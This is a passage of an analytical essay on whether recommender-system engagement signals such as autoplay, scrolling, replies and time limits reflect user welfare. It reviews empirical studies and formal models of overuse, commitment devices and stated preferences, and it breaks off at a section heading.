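Someone who keeps watching could stop or pick something else, but a full-screen clip hides the clock and the rest of the catalogue. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). In a model with both, the coefficient for session length fell to 0.18. In interviews, participants described losing track of time.

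The sample was small and mostly undergraduate, but the result suggests that watch time alone is a poor measure of unwanted use. The gap can also miss unwanted use, since someone may overstay while keeping track of the time, and that choice passes the information test.

Autoplay makes it harder to tell whether the user chose to watch. Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer acts, so the viewing record looks the same whether the viewer is awake or asleep. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports a trial with 76 American users, half of whom turned autoplay off for at least ten days. Those who turned it off watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the control group, their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter, and they took 24 seconds longer between episodes.

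Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. One participant said having to start each episode made them notice they were on their third episode, which is some evidence of inattention under autoplay. Others disliked reaching for the remote. They all answered without knowing the results, so those who wanted autoplay back may not have realised how much it lengthened sessions. A researcher could tell them the results and ask again whether they want autoplay on.

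An endless feed requires a swipe for each clip, but users swipe before seeing what comes next. The swipe is evidence that they preferred an unknown clip to stopping, and gives little evidence of whether they wanted the clip that arrived. They can choose well between continuing and stopping if they know roughly how good the feed is and how long they will stay.

For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Xu and Fu (2024) collected screenshots from 17 people's phones every five seconds for a week. Participants were most likely to regret viewing comments and content that an algorithm had recommended, and they especially regretted use they had not intended. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) also link endless scrolling to regret. To apply the information test, a designer would still have to find out whether the regret came from a misunderstanding.

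An angry reply is more deliberate than a swipe, since the user has read the post and could have ignored it or muted its author. But they were choosing how to respond to a post already in front of them, not whether to see more like it. An engineer who adds predicted replies to a ranking score misreads the objection as a request for more. The user has made a mistake of their own only if they didn't know that replying would bring similar posts and would have kept quiet had they known.

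Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's ranking algorithm with 806 users. They compared the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each user with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's choices expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (0.24 standard deviations). Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. The algorithm combined several kinds of predicted engagement, so the audit cannot show how much replies contributed to these results.

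A notification gives someone a reason to leave what they were doing and open the app, but it doesn't show them what the session will be like. Ahmed and colleagues describe research that treats notifications and app icons as cues for automatic habits. They also cite a six-week experiment with 280 people in which a short wait, with an option to cancel, cut app openings by 57%. This doesn't show that 57% of openings were mistakes, because the wait also made opening the app more annoying. The case for not treating an opening as welfare-relevant is stronger if the notification was misleading, or if the user expected to stay for a minute and stayed for an hour.

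Returning unprompted is the most promising of these signals. The user decides while away from the feed, chooses the app over whatever else they could be doing, and knows from experience what it is like. But nobody can tell from the log whether they came for a purpose or out of habit. In a study of 86,402 app sessions that Ahmed and colleagues cite, this difference predicted how meaningful people found a session, while the session's length did not.

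The table applies the three rules to each signal. "Drop" assumes that the user would have chosen differently with a correct understanding.

| Signal | All choices counted | Characterisation failure | Long-run criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on a misleading headline | Keep | Drop | Does not correct the false belief |
| Click on an accurate headline | Keep | Keep | Overrule if later costs outweigh the pleasure |
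| Skip | Keep, mainly as evidence about the opening | Drop if the opening misrepresented the rest | Overrule if the skipped item was better in the long run |
| Continued watching | Keep | Drop if the user lost track of time or forgot the alternatives | Overrule knowing overuse |
| Autoplay continuation | Keep if the user was awake and able to stop it | Drop if the user did not notice how much had played | Overrule knowing overuse |
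| Endless scroll | Keep, as a choice of an unseen item over stopping | Drop if the user misjudged the feed or the length of the session | Overrule knowing overuse |
| Angry reply | Keep, as a choice to reply | Drop if the user did not know that replies bring similar posts | Overrule if later costs outweigh the satisfaction |
| Opening after a notification | Keep | Drop if the notification misled or the user misjudged the session | Overrule if the session displaced something better in the long run |
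| Returning unprompted | Keep | Usually keep | Overrule if the session displaced something better in the long run |

Clicks on misleading headlines fail the information test, and removing present bias would not help, because a perfectly patient reader can also be deceived. Overuse by someone who understands the consequences fails only the long-run criterion. A platform that adopted the information test alone would stop learning from clicks on deceptive headlines, but it would still learn from all 180 clips watched by a user who knew exactly what harm staying up would do.

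### A model of sessions that run too long

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model knowing overuse on a platform that wants only to make its users happy. They divide the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and four quantities describe what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
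- *W* is what the user would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive system, which then moves to the next item before the reflective system can decide.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *q* the content's "span" and *p* its "moreishness", the quality that makes people reach for another potato chip. The user wants the first part of a session, up to the point where their reflective system would stop, but the session may run past that point.

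Let *L* be the expected length of the wanted part. It always contains one item, after which there is a probability *q* that the user is back where they started. So *L* = 1 + *qL*, which gives *L* = 1/(1 − *q*). For the overrun, let *M* be the expected number of further items once the reflective system has had enough. The user leaves at once unless the last item hooked them. If it did, they watch one more and face the same situation again. So *M* = *p*(1 + *M*), which gives *M* = *p*/(1 − *p*). Adding the two gives:

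expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Each item in the wanted part brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Each item in the overrun gives the reflective system nothing and uses up time worth *W*. Therefore:

expected net utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *Wp*/(1 − *p*)

(One sentence in the paper gives *q* as the probability that the user is done after an item. The formulas require 1 − *q*, which is also how the paper defines it elsewhere.)

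The reflective system decides whether to open the app, and it foresees the overrun. If expected net utility is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero. With *q* = 0.9, *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the results are:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected length if the user comes | Expected net utility if the user comes | Does the user come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Yes |
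| 0.9 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 10 − 9 = 1 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 10 + 19 = 29 | 10 − 19 = −9 | No |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions grow longer until *p* reaches 10/11, or about 0.91. At that point, the average session has 20 items and the user gains nothing from visiting. If *p* rises any further, the user quits. Engagement would therefore climb steadily and then collapse, which may be why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

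Sessions also vary by chance. At *p* = 0.9 the user is right to open the app, since they gain 1 on average. But if the wanted part lasts ten items, there is a 31% chance that they overrun by eleven or more, which leaves them worse off than if they had stayed away. They may regret the session without having misjudged anything when they opened the app. The information test therefore gives no reason to exclude even the overrun.

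Calling the overrun bad depends on treating the reflective system's preferences as the user's own. Kleinberg and colleagues assume this rather than derive it. They also write in their conference poster for the same work, ["We think of System 2 as the agent's true preferences"](Kleinberg and colleagues).

An analyst who gave some weight to the impulsive system could draw the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. Suppose each clip in the overrun were worth 1.2 to the user rather than nothing. At *p* = 0.95, the overrun would then add 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 instead of subtracting 19. Bernheim and Taubinsky's objection to the long-run criterion also applies here, because the user may endorse what they are doing while they do it.

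### When a longer session is good news

A platform cannot set *p*, *q* and *v* directly. It selects content by features it can observe, such as topic or length, and each selection comes with some combination of the three hidden quantities. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the *content manifold*. When engineers test one selection against another, they move from one combination to another but see only how session length changes.

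Suppose they try a new selection and the average session grows from 11 items to 19. If *p* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the user's net utility fell from 9 to 1. But sessions could also have grown because the content stays interesting for longer. If *p* is still 0.5 and *q* rose from 0.9 to about 0.944, net utility rose from 9 to 17.

A complete record of session lengths would not be enough to determine what sessions are worth to the user, because swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged. For example, if *v* is 6, *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5, the average session has 11 items and is worth 49 to the user. With *p* and *q* swapped, it still has 11 items but is worth only 1.

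Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, because people may also enjoy what hooks them. Suppose *v* = 2 + *p*, with *q* and *W* as in the table. Net utility then rises from 10 at *p* = 0 to about 14.7 at *p* = 0.68, before falling to zero at about *p* = 0.95. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility until *p* reaches about 0.68, but a bad one after that.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value per item. A long series of instructional videos is an example of the second case when one short video would have done. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items have about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility, so the most-watched calculus tutorial, for example, may well be the best one.

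A platform could find out which kind of content it has by inserting a break into the feed. Users who still want more will carry on, while those in an overrun get a chance to leave. It could also check whether people visit less often as sessions grow longer, or compare engagement with satisfaction surveys. Each method requires some assumption about how the feature affects *p*, *q* and *v*. The recommender may also adapt to the intervention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) found that a sleep reminder campaign on a short-video platform increased late-night engagement by 14.75%, because the algorithm learned from how users responded to the promoted content.

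### Whether quick choices make rankings more biased

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommenders favour quick, reactive behaviour because it is more frequent and easier to predict than deliberate behaviour. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested the related idea that algorithms trained on more automatic choices pick up more of people's prejudice.

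In their first experiment, 981 people chose four films from a list recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned each recommendation a name that suggested the stranger's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had fifteen minutes and were told that this was plenty. People in the rushed group were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender shared their race or gender. In the unhurried group, the difference was 1.4 points according to the paper's text and 0.9 according to a regression table.

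Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same set of other participants. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked films from the participant's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no statistically significant preference for own-group films in either the rushed or the unhurried group. The estimated preference was slightly smaller in the rushed group (0.5 points against 0.8). The algorithms still ranked own-group films higher, by 3.3 places after training on rushed choices and 1.9 after training on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over people's individual reasons for choosing a film, so a small but consistent preference accounts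 for more of what it can predict. Ranking films by predicted clicks can then turn a small difference in those predictions into a gap of several places. The experiment is evidence that algorithms can magnify a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves, but not that hurrying made these men more biased.

Agan (2025) registered a larger trial with white men, also titled *Automating Automaticity*. It would compare no rush with a five-minute limit and, separately, with a one-minute limit, with 1,600 participants in each comparison. The design can detect an effect of 2.1 points, about the size of the extra bias under time pressure in the first experiment. The registration, last updated in July 2025, contains no results.

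Agan and colleagues also compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, which people react to fairly automatically, while People You May Know suggests friends, whom people choose with more care. Among 662 American users, News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than other posts that the user had rated equally worth seeing. Among 200 users in India, the corresponding gap for religion was 1.11 places. The researchers detected no such bias in friend suggestions in either country. This fits their theory, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and the Indian sample was too small to rule out a gap of up to 0.84 places in friend suggestions.

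People sometimes choose quickly because they know what they like, so a hurried choice doesn't prove that they misunderstood the options. But someone with no time to read the reviews is poorly placed to take in information, and Bernheim and Rangel call a choice situation provisionally suspect on that ground. An engineer could therefore give quick behaviour less weight without ignoring it.

Agan and colleagues propose a more precise correction that uses two behaviours, one more automatic than the other. Suppose users favour their own group by 3 points in what they let play and by 2 points in what they comment on. If commenting carries half as much automatic bias as playing, the bias is 2 points in playing and 1 in commenting, which leaves a real preference of 1 point for their own group. If it carries three-quarters as much, the biases are 4 and 3 points, and the real preference is 1 point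 for the other group. The result depends heavily on this ratio, which engineers would have to estimate from surveys about how much thought people give to each behaviour. Even with a good estimate, some deliberate acts would not be endorsements. An angry reply takes more thought than letting a video play, but the person who writes it may still want to see fewer such posts.

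## Limits set in advance, the price of access, and stated preferences

Users also save films for later, set time limits, close accounts and answer surveys, often when they aren't looking at a platform's feed. This evidence may be better than anything in the log because users aren't tempted by the next clip at those moments. Its quality depends on what they gave up, what they thought the alternative was, and whether they were making a choice at all.

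### Films saved for later

The conflict between the documentary and the clips also appears in DVD-by-post rental records. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied four months of rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted, and whenever they returned a film, Quickflix posted them the highest one on the list that it had in stock. For a flat fee, they could keep three films at home for as long as they liked. The order of the list showed what customers chose in advance, and the order of returns showed roughly what they chose to watch first once they had the films at home.

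Volunteers had rated 500 of the films on how far each was something one *should* watch, for its long-term benefit, and how far it was something one *wants* to watch, for immediate pleasure. Milkman and colleagues subtracted the "want" score from the "should" score and used genre, age and other features to extend the result to the company's whole library. Documentaries scored highest. The same customer kept a film about 2% longer if it scored one standard deviation higher. The model predicts that a customer would keep a documentary about the Second World War, near the top of the scale, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, near the bottom.

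The researchers then took 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had listed and received one after the other. Customers returned the two in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film was more of a "should" than the second, and 11.3% of the time when it was less of one.

Present bias predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small. Customers changed their minds nearly as often when the list already put the easier film first, so most reversals must have had some other cause, and a designer who treated every neglected watchlist entry as a lapse of self-control would usually be wrong. Milkman and colleagues call their estimate conservative, because customers had sometimes watched the first film before the second arrived. But if such pairs are equally common in both groups, they lower both rates in the same proportion.

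A customer might also sensibly keep a documentary at home for the rare evening when they want to watch it. Milkman and colleagues reply that the behaviour faded with practice, which sensible behaviour should not do. The effect on how long customers kept a film was about 1.3% instead of 2.1% for those with one standard deviation more past rentals. This is decent evidence of learning, though practice could also teach people how often they will be in the mood for a documentary.

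The researchers also surveyed 121 people who had returned such a pair out of order. About 65% said the easier film was simply more appealing when the moment came, and 31% said they were saving the other for the right mood. Neither group said they had made a mistake. The first answer describes what the person preferred that evening, and someone who trusts choices made in the moment would accept it as stated.

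The user who saves a documentary at four o'clock gives up even less than a Quickflix customer, who had only three places to fill. Saving it doesn't remove the clips or commit the user to watching anything. It shows that they wanted the documentary to be available that night, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted to watch it instead of the clips, since they could save it without choosing between them.

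### Why someone would pay for a time limit

A time limit takes away the user's chance to change their mind. Someone who expected to stop at half past eleven anyway would gain nothing from an app that closes then, so a user who pays for the limit presumably expects to want something later that they don't want now.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this demand on about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together averaged 153 minutes a day. The researchers gave a random 60% of them a feature for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could loosen one mid-session. When they reached a limit, most users could extend their time, some only after a wait of up to twenty minutes, and others could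 not extend it.

Participants weren't paid to use the limit-setting feature, but 89% of those who had it set a limit below their earlier use at some point, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Over twelve weeks, people with the feature spent 22 minutes a day less (16%) on the six apps than people without it. About half of that time went to other apps on the phone. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. About 58% would have given up some money for it, including 20% who would have given up more than $10, and the rest would have given up nothing.

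Take-up can overstate how much people want to bind themselves. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Carrera and others showing that people sometimes accept a commitment because they are confused or want to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues reply that their own participants kept renewing the decision for twelve weeks, whereas Carrera and others studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. People who set tighter limits also tended to report more compulsive phone use and a stronger wish to cut down. 24% of participants said they valued a payment for using their phones less partly because it would give them an incentive, even if they might earn less that way. Together, these replies make it hard to explain the demand for commitment as noise.

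How many people set limits depends on how the limits are offered. The surveys asked participants how much they would ideally use each app, then walked them through setting a matching limit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in a later summary, *Digital addiction*, that most large platforms and phones have similar tools, but few people use them, partly because they are deep in settings menus. So ancillary conditions may affect whether a user sets a limit, just as they affect whether the user keeps watching clips.

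The time limit a user sets may also affect how long they stay. The newsletter article *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes an experiment in which some people chose a limit between three and four minutes, others chose one between ten and forty seconds, and a control group had no limit. People with the shorter limits spent less time than the control group. The article warns that people who set a limit at the longest time they would tolerate may stay longer than they would have with no limit. If so, a designer can't assume that a user who sets a two-hour limit wants to stay for two hours.

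Users who set limits also overrode them. Keeping to the limits would have cut participants' earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but use fell by only 22, and Allcott and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people extending their time. A designer who follows the limit must therefore still decide how to treat extensions. A user might extend a limit to read a friend's long message, which they could not have foreseen when they set it, or to watch one more clip, which may be exactly what the limit was meant to prevent.

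A short wait helps to separate these cases. According to the 2026 summary, if temptation fades quickly, a user deciding now what to do in two minutes chooses almost as calmly as they did in the afternoon, and can still use the app if they need it. The wait matters especially for short clips. In *Just One More Clip*, a model of short-video use, temptation shifts to the next clip each time, and each clip ends before the temptation has worn off. The user in the running example decides every forty seconds and never reaches a calm moment. A designer could give the extension more weight if the user still wanted it after the wait.

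Users who set a limit expect their later choices to conflict with their plan, and at the time they prefer the plan. This can't settle the earlier dispute over whether the plan should take priority, because the limit is just another choice made in advance. Users who set no limit aren't necessarily content, since people who underestimate their own present bias see no need for one. A platform that protected only people who asked for protection would miss those who misjudge themselves most.

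Limits also give evidence about how much people want to use an app, whereas a recommender mostly has to compare items. If a user blocks the app at half past eleven, that is evidence about whether they prefer watching clips to stopping, the two options that P* left unranked, but it doesn't help determine whether they should spend the hour before on a documentary.

### How much use goes beyond the plan

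Allcott and colleagues used a second treatment to measure habit, and found that using an app less now makes people want it less later. They announced a payment three weeks ahead, then paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

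Their model combines this habit with temptation. Let *x* be use in the current period and *s* the stock of habit left by past use. The stock passes to the next period as

next *s* = ρ(*s* + *x*)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share that carries over. In advance, people value each unit of use at its ordinary worth, but when the time comes they act as if it were worth γ more. Each unit of habit adds ζ to the value of further use, and the value of one more unit falls by *h* as use rises. Take the simplest case, a person who ignores the effect of today's use on tomorrow's habit. They carry on until one more unit is worth nothing to them, so temptation adds γ/*h* to their use at once. If use then settles down, the stock settles at ρ*x*/(1 − ρ), and temptation adds

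γ / (*h* − ζρ/(1 − ρ))

which is larger, because yesterday's extra use makes today's more attractive.

Allcott and colleagues took the 22 minutes a day that the limits removed as a cautious estimate of the immediate effect of self-control problems. With habit included, they estimated that these problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The simplified formula gives 48 minutes if the habit term is about 54% as large as *h*, since 22/(1 − 0.54) ≈ 48.

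That 31% is an average over very different people. According to the 2026 summary, self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Applying the same correction to everyone's watch time would therefore subtract too much for some users and too little for others.

The 31% figure also depends on a value judgement. Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance, so the figure measures the gap between plan and behaviour. Calling that gap excess means accepting the long-run criterion. Their estimate that self-control problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for American users of social media, depends on the same criterion. They add that people can overuse something and still benefit from it overall, and they cite estimates that a single platform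 is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

The experiment also gives some idea of how well people plan. Participants without a limit or a payment underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Participants were good at predicting the effects of habit. On average, they expected the payments to reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56, and they foresaw that some effect would remain after the payments ended.

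Yet participants barely acted on their knowledge of habit. If light use this week makes light use easier next week, people who know this should start cutting down before the payments begin. Participants cut only about 5 minutes a day in advance, 12% of what the model predicts for people who take habit fully into account, and they made most of that cut early in the wait, when it would have helped least. This makes characterisation failures harder to find, because a designer who tested whether these users understood habit would find nothing wrong, even though the users chose almost as if they did not understand it.

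### The price of giving up an account

Economists often value a free service by asking how much people would need to be paid to go without it. To encourage honest answers, they draw an offer at random and carry it out for anyone who asked for that amount or less, so overstating or understating the price can hurt people but never help them. Because this choice is deliberate, has money at stake and is made away from the feed, one might expect it to be the steadiest evidence of what users value.

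The price people put on access falls, though, once they have tried going without it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a random group deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These people spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. Afterwards they used Facebook less and put a lower price on it. The researchers conclude that the usual valuations may be too high.

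The lower price has two possible explanations. People may have expected four weeks without Facebook to be worse than it was, in which case the first price rested on a mistaken expectation and the later one is better evidence. Or the weeks away may have weakened a habit, so that Facebook was worth less to them by the end. In that case both prices were right when people gave them, and the later one isn't better evidence. The habit that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured makes the second explanation plausible. An analyst could separate the two by asking people beforehand how they expected to feel during the break and comparing their answers with what they reported at the time.

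The price also depends on which alternative the person has in mind. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to price four weeks without TikTok or Instagram in three ways. The table gives the average answers of students who used the platform.

| What would happen for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
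| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have offered other participants at the university money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Both platforms look valuable by the first price, but by the third, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if the platform disappeared from their campus for the month. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people use something because others do, although they would prefer that nobody did.

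Both prices can be true of one person. We set the value of a world without TikTok at zero, and call the value of using it while others do *u*₁ and the value of being off it while others use it *u*₀. The first price measures *u*₁ − *u*₀ and the third measures *u*₁. The averages for TikTok then imply that *u*₁ is −24 and *u*₀ is −79, since −24 − (−79) = 55. This average student is worse off on TikTok than in a world without it, but would be much worse off as the only one not using it, so they stay.

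These values are approximate, because even the third option would remove only the students who took part. Students also put the chance that the researchers would carry out the mass deactivation at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely gave the platform an even lower value. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore think they have understated the harm. To check that students were not simply hostile to technology or confused by the questions, they repeated the exercise with map apps and found that students wanted those to exist.

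In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that 83% of the students who didn't use TikTok would have paid something to remove it from campus. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said fear of missing out was their main reason for staying.

None of this violates the axioms of consistent choice, because leaving TikTok while one's friends stay and leaving together with them are different options. The trap does not require bias either, since it can catch people who foresee everything and have perfect self-control. But it limits what any rule for selecting choices can achieve, because each user clicks, sets a limit or closes an account while everyone else's use stays the same. Even if a platform counted only its users' calmest and best-informed individual choices, those choices might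 not show that most of the users wish the platform did not exist.

The price people put on a whole account is also a poor guide to how much they value the last hour they spend on it. Students wanted about $50 to give up a platform for a month, while participants in the earlier experiment gave up nearly an hour a day across six apps for $2.50 an hour. The samples differ, but the results are compatible, because people can value their friends' news highly and the twentieth clip hardly at all. A recommender has to rank individual clips, which it can't do from the price of a whole account.

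### What a rating or a written instruction can establish

Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students whether they would prefer to live in a world without each platform. Among users, 33% said yes for TikTok and 57% for Instagram, whereas the figures based on the prices they gave were 60% and 46%. The two measures therefore disagree about which platform is the greater trap. The questions differed slightly, since one was about the world and the other about a month on campus, and individual students' answers to the two were strongly correlated. Still, a designer who had only one set of answers would have been wrong about which platform ranked higher in the other.

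A choice gives the user one outcome in place of another. A user who picks clips over a documentary, for example, goes without the documentary. Rating the documentary five stars doesn't give the user either one or require them to give anything up. The rating is a *report* of what the user thinks, or of what they want the platform to believe they think. Five stars could mean "I enjoyed it", "it is well made" or "people should see this".

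A written instruction can be a choice or a stated preference. If the user writes "no clips after eleven" and the app obeys, they have made an advance choice with the same standing as a time limit. If the app passes the sentence to a model that may or may not show fewer clips, the user can't know what they are choosing. Ratings also become more like choices once people learn that a low rating changes their feed, because they may then use ratings to steer it.

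The methods in the earlier sections differ in how much they rely on users' reports. P* does not use them, and Bernheim uses them only to detect misunderstandings and to predict informed choices. Under the long-run criterion, a survey can substitute for an advance choice that the platform never observed. The enrichment model relies on reports most, because nobody can solve it without ratings. Sugden's criterion gives reports no special status, but it favours letting users turn them into instructions that the system follows.

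People's stated preferences can differ from their behaviour even when the two are measured minutes apart. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave American social media users aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then saw eight different posts from the same kinds of source and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but they had engaged with such posts no more than with others in the one-minute feed. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues found a similar gap for political tweets.

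Kim and colleagues' result can't show how common the gap is, because they screened out the people who had none and analysed only twenty who did. They also set a loose threshold, counting participants as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of content one coin or none. With ten coins and eight posts, an even split is 1.25 coins each, so giving one coin is weak evidence of wanting to avoid something. The interviews are more informative. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and then received many more, which suggests that they had not understood what the like would lead to. Under the information test, that is a reason to disregard the like.

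### Idealised answers, missing answers and poor forecasts

People's stated preferences may describe who they would like to be. A user who tells a survey that they want more documentaries might be bored if their feed showed them more. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking participants to design a feed for an invented character, such as a politically undecided eighteen-year-old. The resulting rankings put trustworthy sources near the top and differed from a ranking by popularity even more than random orderings did. But participants were now saying what somebody else ought to see, which may be good evidence about their values but is weak evidence about what they would benefit from seeing themselves.

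The participants' feeds were also about as politically varied as the popularity ranking. This only slightly eases the fear that ranking by stated preference would show people only views they already hold, because the researchers had made the pool of fifteen posts politically mixed.

A better reply to the charge of self-flattery is to check what people say against choices with real consequences. Participants in the limits experiment who said they wanted to cut down set tighter limits and valued having them more. Students who said they wanted a world without TikTok tended to offer money for a month without it. Both correlations suggest that such statements are more than flattery. However, these statements are about how much people use an app. A stated taste for documentaries would need its own test, perhaps offering users a small payment to have clips removed for a week.

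Most users will never answer most survey questions. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody can be asked about every item they see, and that answers about a few items are hard to extend to the rest. The people who do answer may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 users finish a late session and 600 of them wish they had stopped earlier. If 1% of those 600 and 5% of the other 400 answer a survey, the platform receives 26 answers, of which 6, or 23%, express regret, when the true share is 60%. Collecting more answers in the same way would not correct the error.

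One way to ask less often is to let people describe their tastes once, in their own words. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared free-form written profiles with records of which items each user had interacted with. For new users with little history, predictions from the text were much better than those from collaborative filtering, the standard method of predicting from the behaviour of similar users. The text-based predictions remained competitive as histories grew, and combining the two sources worked best. A language model could also condense the profiles into a short, readable table of features that kept most of their predictive value.

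This answers the complaint about burden, but the test measured prediction. A user who writes "I always end up watching clips at night" in a profile is describing a problem, while one who writes "I love clips at night" is describing a pleasure. Either profile could predict the night's viewing very well, so a system that scores profiles by how well they predict behaviour would learn to show clips to both users. To make use of the difference, its designer has to decide that the first user's statement matters for more than its predictive accuracy.

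People also forecast badly, which makes their plans and stated wishes less reliable. The 4% error in the limits experiment is small, but those participants had just seen their recent use and stood to earn a few dollars for an accurate prediction. A user who sets a limit at four in the afternoon usually has neither the record nor the incentive. A platform can easily supply the record. Before it asks for a limit, a rating or an instruction, it can show the user when their last ten late sessions began and ended, and how long they had meant to stay if they had said so at the time. The platform would then have more reason to let the user's answer override the log than if the user had answered from memory, although the user would still be answering in the afternoon, before they were tired.

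## When the recommender selects the situations in which users choose

A platform that shows users their viewing records before asking them to set a limit has arranged a choice situation to get better evidence. It also arranges every other choice situation in the app, usually to increase viewing. Bernheim and Rangel take the set of choice situations as given and ask which should count, but on a platform, a system trained on past choices decides which situations occur. Bernheim and Rangel do not discuss recommenders, so anyone who applies their method to a feed has to infer the consequences from their definitions.

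### Menus missing from the log

The framework assumes that every finite menu occurs in G, the welfare-relevant domain. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) puts Netflix's American catalogue at about 7,000 titles, enough for 24.5 million pairs and 57 billion sets of three. If a menu is whatever appears on the screen, the log covers a tiny fraction of these menus, and an even smaller one when the recommender repeats its successful screens. The log contains only one menu, the whole catalogue, if a menu is everything the user could find by searching, and that menu changes slightly as titles are added and removed.

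Leaving out a single menu can make the ranking cyclic. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a person who picks a over b, b over c and c over a in pairs, but a when offered all three. Without the three-item menu, the analyst no longer knows that the person sometimes picks a when c is available, so c P* a holds as well as a P* b and b P* c. The set of three then has no optimum, although each pair still does.

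The same could happen on a phone screen with room for two items, though this extrapolates from the example. Let a be the documentary, b a concert film and c the clips. A platform that followed P* would replace the documentary with the clips, the clips with the concert film, and the concert film with the documentary, and would count each change as an improvement.

Bernheim and Rangel point out that the problem disappears once the analyst knows what the person would pick from all three, whether by observing it or by extrapolating from a reliable model. Platforms have prediction models, but a model that gives each item a single score cannot reproduce a cycle. It has to break the cycle somewhere, and where it does so depends partly on how often the recommender shows each pair, even if the person's choice from each pair stays the same. If the log has a thousand screens each of {a, b} and {b, c}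 but only ten of {a, c}, the best-fitting scores rank a first and c last. If {a, b} is the rare screen instead, they rank b first and a last.

Engineers can partly correct for what an earlier system showed. The usual method, *off-policy evaluation*, gives extra weight to records of items that the old system showed rarely. If it showed the documentary in ten sessions out of a thousand and a new system would show it in five hundred, each of the ten records counts fifty times. If the old system never showed the documentary, it left no records to weight. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, call this the core problem in evaluating recommenders, because a better system ought to find the good items that users never saw.

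### A log without conflicts

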